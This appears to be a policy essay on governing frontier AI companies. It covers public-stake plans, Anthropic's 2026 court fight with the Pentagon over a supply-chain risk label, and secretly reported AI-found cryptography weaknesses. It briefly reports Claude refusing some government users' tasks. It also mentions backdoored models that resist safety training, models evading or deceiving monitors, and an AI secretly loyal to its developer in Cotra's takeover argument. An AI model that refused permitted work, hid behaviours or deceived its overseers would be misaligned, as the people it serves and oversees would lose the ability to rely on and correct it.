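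Lockwood also doubted that a large supplier would ever withhold its products from the government over a political disagreement. That doubt was reasonable at the time, but in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use Claude.

Tan and colleagues propose a more modest plan that avoids some of these problems. Governments already buy a great deal of AI and could attach conditions to that spending. Any developer that took public funds for a model would have to let auditors in and keep old versions available for testing, and an organization independent of the developer would run the computers. This would give the public some of the insight that Schneier and Sanders wanted, without requiring a new federal laboratory, but only into companies that need the money.

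### One large project

Other proposals start from the idea that frontier AI is too dangerous to leave to competing companies. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. In that programme, Lockheed Martin built the aircraft, and allied countries received work and access according to what they paid. The AI partners would begin with a pilot, invest more if it succeeded, and eventually bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best.

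| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgements. The allied project comes first on five qualities and last on feasibility. Feasibility matters a great deal because a project's safety benefits no one if the project never starts. Allies could bargain for a place in the allied project by threatening to keep their chips, energy and researchers for their own project. But Belfield doubts this threat because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection.

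One of Belfield's main arguments has weakened since 2024. He expected the computers for a frontier model to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He thought a business spending that much would be "betting the company", whereas allies could share the cost. The four largest corporate spenders now invest that much in a few months. Governments could still want a joint project for its safety or legitimacy, but the companies no longer obviously need their money.

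A national project might start without the companies' consent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government brought all work on AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task) into one project under its control. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to accept contracts and can direct scarce supplies. The government could use these powers to claim so much of the country's computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

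Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. The project's engineers would report dangerous abilities in a model to the leadership and would have a protected way to dissent. They would also have to stop at fixed points until they could show that continuing was safe. Congress would create a board of technical experts to oversee the project, with the legal power to block the training of a new model or an expansion of what a model is allowed to do.

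These safeguards have to constrain the government itself. Belfield warns that a national project would concentrate power and that officials could use it to undermine democracy. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, hid its spending from the cabinet, the vice-president and nearly all of Congress. A secret AI project could do the same, and if someone sued, the government could ask the judge to exclude the evidence as a state secret. This secrecy might make it harder for the public to question a federal laboratory about its models than to question xAI about its turbines.

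An expert board would help only if the president could not dismiss its members. In 2025 President Trump removed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law that protected them, and the Supreme Court allowed one of those dismissals to take effect while the case continued. A state-led project would therefore also need congressional committees that could see secret results and cut its budget, and judges who could hear complaints from the people it harmed. A public project does have one advantage over a company, since voters can remove the government that runs it, but they can do so only every few years and only if they know what it has done.

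### Shares for the public

Some AI company leaders have offered the public a share of the profits. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give 5%. *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) reports that OpenAI itself offered between 1% and 5% and had discussed the offer with the White House for more than a year. The shares would be donated to a fund like Alaska's, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that the plan is preliminary and would probably need Congress to act.

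Anthropic chose to keep control of its gift. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a fund if stockholders approved. The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs. With the founders' and employees' pledges, about 20% of Anthropic's shares are meant for the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). If the company were worth $2 trillion, the 5% alone would be worth $100 billion.

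Musk recommended that Anthropic give the shares straight to the public, and the next day promised one SpaceX share to every child in America. ABC News' *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) calculates the cost from the share price at the time:

73 million children × $146.03 ≈ $10.66 billion

Musk did not explain how the children would receive their shares.

None of these plans gives the public much control. Anthropic wholly owns its fund, so it decides how to spend the money. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, and in any case the founders keep voting control through a special share, as Mowshowitz notes. A child with one SpaceX share has only a small investment, and 73 million such shareholders would find it hard to act together.

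A government fund with 5% of OpenAI could do slightly more, because it could sue the directors. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, holders of at least 2% of the shares can sue if the directors fail to do so. The fund might lose, since judges give directors wide discretion, but it could at least make them explain a decision in court. It still could not choose the directors, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints them.

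The government might also become less willing to regulate a company it partly owned, a conflict that *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises. The worry is reasonable, though the federal government already takes 21% of a company's taxable profits, which gives it a larger interest in those profits than a 5% stake would. The main difference is that officials could watch the price of a stake every day, and citizens who expected a dividend might object to any rule that reduced their payments.

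Two American deals from 2025 show that profit and control can be separated. The government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government received a single "golden share" that pays nothing but lets the president block decisions such as closing certain plants or moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI company could let the president block the release of a model without the government owning any of the profits. The president would not have to give a reason unless Congress wrote that duty into the terms.

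## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States government, which owned no shares in Anthropic, tried to change the company's policy on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a national security risk and told other firms to stop dealing with it. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the Pentagon could do this.

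### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic wrote looser terms for the military than for its other customers, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied on the contract to enforce both limits. The Pentagon accepted them for about two years. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

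That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

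In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second implies that the military cannot do without it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

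The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

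Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### What the designation does

Congress let the defence secretary exclude a risky supplier without the usual notice and hearing because it worried that hostile states or criminals might plant faulty parts or malicious code in military systems. An excluded company cannot sell to the Pentagon for sensitive systems, and other contractors cannot include its products in what they supply for those systems. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the government more typically uses this label for companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments.

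Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same acts, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
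| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

Neither law lets the secretary forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the excluded company. The government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute authorized that part of Hegseth's order.

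### Why the courts disagreed

Lin suspended all the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She held that the 2010 law concerns covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the four-page assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic.

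Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not, because it hands over a finished model that it cannot access afterwards, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

The D.C. Circuit took that worry more seriously. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The two judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean operating or controlling something, whether or not the motive is bad, so the definition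 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority had some evidence that restrictions could interfere with government use of Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Lin's order describes one such problem from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

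Hidden behaviour in a new model is also a real technical problem. In 2024 Anthropic researchers planted harmful behaviours in test models and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove them. But the Pentagon would face the same risk with OpenAI, Google or any other developer, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon was therefore relying mainly on its distrust of Anthropic.

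Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026). In her opinion she argued that "manipulate" should mean a deliberate, deceptive act, because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because the majority's reading would extend the law to many ordinary software licences.

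The difference between the two laws explains part of the split. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. But the courts also disagreed about free speech and fair procedure, even though the same constitutional rights applied in both cases.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The courts were partly judging different acts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, whereas Lin also reviewed the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which did much more than end a contract. Still, Michael's memo supports Lin's finding, because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile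 manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

On procedure, Lin held that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to reply before acting. She relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to act quickly and could hear the company afterwards. It also held that the lack of notice no longer mattered, since Hegseth had considered Anthropic's objections and rejected them in June. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

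On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

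Until then, both rulings apply. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains that contractors cannot use Claude on Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, and that civilian agencies can keep buying it.

### What it cost each side

The Pentagon agreement itself was a very small part of Anthropic's business:

- $200 million ÷ 2 years = $100 million a year, at most
- $100 million ÷ $30 billion (annualized revenue at the end of March 2026) ≈ 0.3%

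By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $185 million a day, so the whole agreement was worth little more than a day's revenue.

Anthropic expected to lose much more on its sales to the government through other contractors. It told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company puts its lost business in the billions.

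Even a $3 billion loss would equal about 18% of the $17.0 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter alone. The dispute did not stop the company from selling shares to the public in November. The government argued in court that Anthropic's growth showed it had suffered little harm. Lin gave this argument little weight because she had suspended the measures in March, and most of the growth the government cited came later. The figures show that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Hegseth's order to contractors had stayed in force.

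Hegseth's order could have threatened Anthropic's computing capacity. Anthropic's three cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all sell services to the military, and the order, read literally, forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A government can put this kind of pressure on a developer that rents its computers much more easily than on one that owns them. Lin suspended the order after four weeks, and all three companies kept supplying Anthropic.

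The Pentagon had its own trouble replacing Claude. Michael said in May that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, and promised that this would never happen again. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected in September to move the last classified work off Claude by October. The change took about seven months, slightly longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had allowed. Anthropic therefore had some leverage over the Pentagon, but not enough to make it accept the two prohibitions, because other developers were willing to sell.

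Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

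### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's best argument is that Amodei, whom nobody elected, should not set conditions on the military, because voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance. If every supplier could add its own conditions, generals would have to plan operations around the moral views of several companies, and those views might change when a company got a new chief executive. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the president and the defence secretary should balance the risks.

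The argument is also practical, because no commander would want to call a company for permission during an attack. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. But an officer who depended on Claude could reasonably have worried that Anthropic would object to the next operation.

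Anthropic can accept most of this and still make its best argument. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. A supplier can still decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, much as an engineer can refuse to certify a bridge for heavier lorries, and the customer can then buy from someone else. The developer also knows better than most people where its model fails. Anthropic stated its limits openly and offered to help with the handover. It objected to the punishment, which extended to agencies with no military role and to companies that had never used Claude for the Pentagon.

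These positions conflict less than the two sides' rhetoric suggests. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her order does not require it to buy Claude. If democratic control only requires that the military can get an unrestricted model from some company, that requirement was met when OpenAI and others agreed to sell. The Pentagon would need the power to punish a refusal only if no other supplier were good enough. In that case, it would be more honest to invoke the Defense Production Act, which applies to essential products, than to label the supplier a danger.

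### What other contractors fear

Technology companies that sell to the government worry that the D.C. Circuit's ruling could reach them too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a law against foreign espionage has become a possible means of pressure in contract negotiations. The majority took "deny", another word in the 2018 law, to mean declining to grant or allow something. On that reading, a mapping company whose licence allowed only 500 users would be denying a function to the 501st, and the Pentagon could call the company a supply chain risk if it thought the limit unreasonable.

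Some contractors had used Claude to write software already built into products for the government, and trade associations told Lin that their members did not know which rules applied to such work. When Lin ruled in August, the head of another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, welcomed the end of the uncertainty. The D.C. Circuit's decision four weeks later renewed that uncertainty.

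These groups represent sellers, who prefer a customer with fewer powers. Henderson had no such interest, and she warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label. The Pentagon could suffer too, because a supplier that finds its model unreliable in combat now has a reason to keep quiet about it, or at least to avoid putting a limit into the contract.

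### Accountability and obedience

The Pentagon exercised control over Anthropic without holding it to account in Bovens's sense. Hegseth demanded that the company accept a contract term but did not ask it to justify its conduct to a body that could hear both sides. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, and in his memo Michael even counted the company's public explanations against it. Obeying an elected government does not necessarily make a company accountable to the public, which includes people whom the government might want to watch. A ban on mass surveillance protects those people from the same officials who wanted the ban removed.

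Anthropic was not accountable to the public for its refusal either. Its leaders chose the two prohibitions after dropping most of the others, and they could drop these too. Many Americans may be glad that Anthropic kept them, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

The lawsuits held the government accountable more than they did Anthropic. The Pentagon had to hand over its records and defend its reasons, some of them unsuccessfully. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when Lin asked whether the government would break the law if it ended a contract only to stop criticism of the president.

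### What Congress could have settled

Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the military can use a model for anything the law allows, and Congress had left much of that undefined. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Government agencies can also buy large amounts of data about Americans from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and AI makes it much cheaper to combine that data into profiles of individuals.

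Congress could have prohibited both uses, which would have excluded them from "all lawful uses." It could also have allowed them with conditions, such as a human decision before each strike or a warrant before each search. Anthropic might still have refused on the ground that Claude was not reliable enough, but it would have had a harder time arguing that the law had not caught up with the technology. Either way, elected representatives would have debated the limits in public, instead of leaving Michael and Amodei to negotiate them in a contract.

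Congress could also decide what happens to a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. To protect Anthropic, such a rule would have to cover designations under the 2018 law as well as the 2010 one, because the designation that survived in court rests on the 2018 law. The Pentagon could still stop buying from a company that refused.

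The 2010 law had already given Congress a chance to question Hegseth. Before using the law, he had to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that left out this information, and Lin noted that Congress never asked for it.

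## The cryptography findings and companies that know more than states

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in public, so courts and Congress could examine their dispute. Another matter between AI companies and the US government stayed secret for months. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

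### How serious the weaknesses might be

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that someone else may be tapping. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer adds a known point on a curve to itself a secret number of times. An eavesdropper can see the starting point and the result, but it is very hard to work out the secret number from them.

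A mathematical weakness lets an attacker undo such a calculation with less work than experts thought necessary, but the remaining work may still be enormous. The best general attack known before 2026 on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose someone found an attack that took only 2¹⁰⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need:

- 2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 11 trillion years, for the old attack
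- 2¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years, for the new one

Cryptographers would call this curve broken, though nobody could yet use the attack to read a message.

Anthropic and OpenAI said that their findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. However, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

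Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings weakened some algorithms or defeated them completely. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects some outside experts' guesses. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, came to a similar view by studying which algorithms the government had flagged in its guidance.

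Many people also confused the secret findings with research Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research described a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and the companies said the secret weaknesses were unrelated to it.

### Who decided what to disclose

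Anthropic and OpenAI first had to decide whether to tell anyone about the findings. They told the US government, and from then on consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". VandeHei reports that both companies and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models. Other people learned of the findings in stages.

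| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | That AI companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics of encryption |
| By 2 December | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Details that it could not share |
| 2 December | The public | That AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
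| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That the discovery was new and valid |
| 5 December | The public | That Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses with unreleased models |

The NSA and two other agencies made the first public announcement, and assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The two messages are compatible because replacing a large organisation's encryption takes years, but they were hard to interpret without the details. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, Ma (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who confirmed that his company "were briefed on something" and advised people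 to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week.

Britain's confirmation helped establish that the discovery was real. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Even a close ally therefore received the information on terms set by the United States.

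The companies may not have known more than the NSA. The agency employs many mathematicians and keeps their successes secret, so it might have found the same weaknesses years earlier. Soghoian raises this possibility but has no evidence for it. If the NSA did find them, it had been able to exploit encryption that Americans also relied on, and the companies' reports threatened to expose an advantage it wanted to keep. Because the NSA both breaks codes and protects them, it may not be the best judge of when the public should hear about a weakness.

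No American law appears to have required Anthropic or OpenAI to report these findings. A 2026 executive order on the security of advanced AI relies on developers to give the government access to their models voluntarily, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes closer. It requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and submit summaries every quarter, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). But the law does not specify what information about internal use the summaries must contain, so a developer could perhaps comply without mentioning a particular mathematical discovery.

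The government was not clearly obliged to tell the public either. It has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it knows about. Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also criticises NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, for issuing a short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. As he understands it, the outside experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

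There were good reasons to withhold the methods. Someone who finds an ordinary software bug can tell the manufacturer, wait for a fix and then publish. Nobody can fix a weakness in the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the algorithm wherever they use it, and publishing before they finish would help attackers. Naming only the affected algorithms would have revealed less and helped organisations decide what to replace first, but it might still have helped skilled attackers work out where to look. The companies and the NSA weighed these risks together, but no court, congressional committee or other public body is known to have reviewed their decision.

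### The reported request to pause

Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, reports that the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research. The agency wanted to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause but adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), and the companies had announced no pause.

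Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing such research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use. But cryptographers trust an algorithm largely because many people have tried to break it and failed, and Goldwasser thinks AI can make these tests more demanding. She also doubts that a country or a few AI companies can keep a mathematical discovery to themselves. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though this does not obviously bias her towards finding weaknesses.

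One case supports parts of both positions. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They made their cipher resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two academics in Israel, discovered it independently and published it in 1990. The secrecy lasted about sixteen years, long enough to be useful, but did not prevent the rediscovery.

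Such a secret would probably not last sixteen years now. OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses within a few months, and other developers are not far behind. Nobody has said whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. A pause would still have some value if it prevented theft while organisations replaced their encryption. But if only American companies paused, they would also find fewer weaknesses in time to warn anyone. Goldwasser has the better argument about research in general, but it is weaker when the companies use it to defend research whose results other cryptographers cannot check.

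If VandeHei is right, the NSA's role goes well beyond cryptography. He reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and largely approves of it. Such reviews would give the government considerable control over the companies, but the public cannot tell which models it blocked, why, or whether it treated competitors equally.

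### Models that the public cannot use

Developers normally use a new model themselves before they sell it. They need time to test it, and their engineers can immediately use it for software, experiments and training data for the next model. Anthropic, for example, was already using Mythos widely within the company during the later stages of the model's development. Before a new model's release, outsiders who judge a company by its published models will underestimate what the company can do.

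Some models remain restricted after release. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Restricting access in this way gives defenders a better chance to find and repair software flaws before attackers have similar tools. But Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, and a hospital or foreign government that it turns down can do little except try another developer.

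Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to know more about the models that developers use internally. Most earlier researchers defined an internal deployment as one that only the developer's own organisation could use. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, training, evaluation or the maintenance of important infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. This seems sensible, because a model with access to its successor's training data can damage that data whether or not it is on sale.

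They propose disclosures in four areas:

| Area | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and their share of the computing used inside the company |
| Usage | What tasks they perform, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
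| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can deceive the monitors |
| Governance | Who can use the models, which uses the company prohibits, and how it responds to worrying behaviour |

A developer would report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. If a growing share of the developer's computing went to internal models, outsiders could infer that AI was taking over more of the research. The number of hours a model worked alone would give them some idea of how much harm an unnoticed error could do.

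Companies have reason to object to this because competitors might learn about a new model months before its release and hurry to catch up. Attackers, or a model evading supervision, could also use a detailed description of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They admit that disclosure could still hurt a company, since a regulator may dislike what it learns.

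These disclosures would have partly helped with the cryptography findings. Developers would have had to report any sudden improvement in an important area such as cyberattacks, so a regulator could have asked questions even if the company had not volunteered the findings. The public would still have received only a summary. The regulator would also have needed staff who could understand the answers, and VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency able to do this work.

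### Could a company overpower states?

A company that knows about a weakness before most governments has an advantage, but a limited one. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra considers how such an advantage could grow until a state could no longer control the company. The argument does not require the AI to rebel, and works even if the AI does exactly what the company wants. It has these premises:

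1. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example to find software flaws, detect fraud, filter propaganda and stop armed drones.
2. The leading AI companies are now only a few months apart.
3. AI will come to do much of the research that improves AI, and progress will then become much faster.
4. When progress is faster, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger difference in ability.
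5. The difference may become so large that neither human institutions nor any other company's AI can defend against the leader's.
6. The leader could sell the government an AI that was secretly loyal to the company, or keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

Cotra concludes that one company might gain the power of a state without having to answer to anyone. Her argument is conditional, and depends above all on the size of the lead and on how much AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, can illustrate how the two interact. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If a company is three months ahead and its competitors follow the same path three months later, its lead is:

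- 14 × 0.25 = 3.5 points at the recent pace
- 140 × 0.25 = 35 points if progress becomes ten times faster

A lead of 35 points equals two and a half years of progress at the recent pace. Nobody knows what such a lead would mean in practice, and the competitors might catch up sooner by copying the leader or hiring its staff. But the example shows why small gaps between today's models do not refute Cotra's argument, which assumes them.

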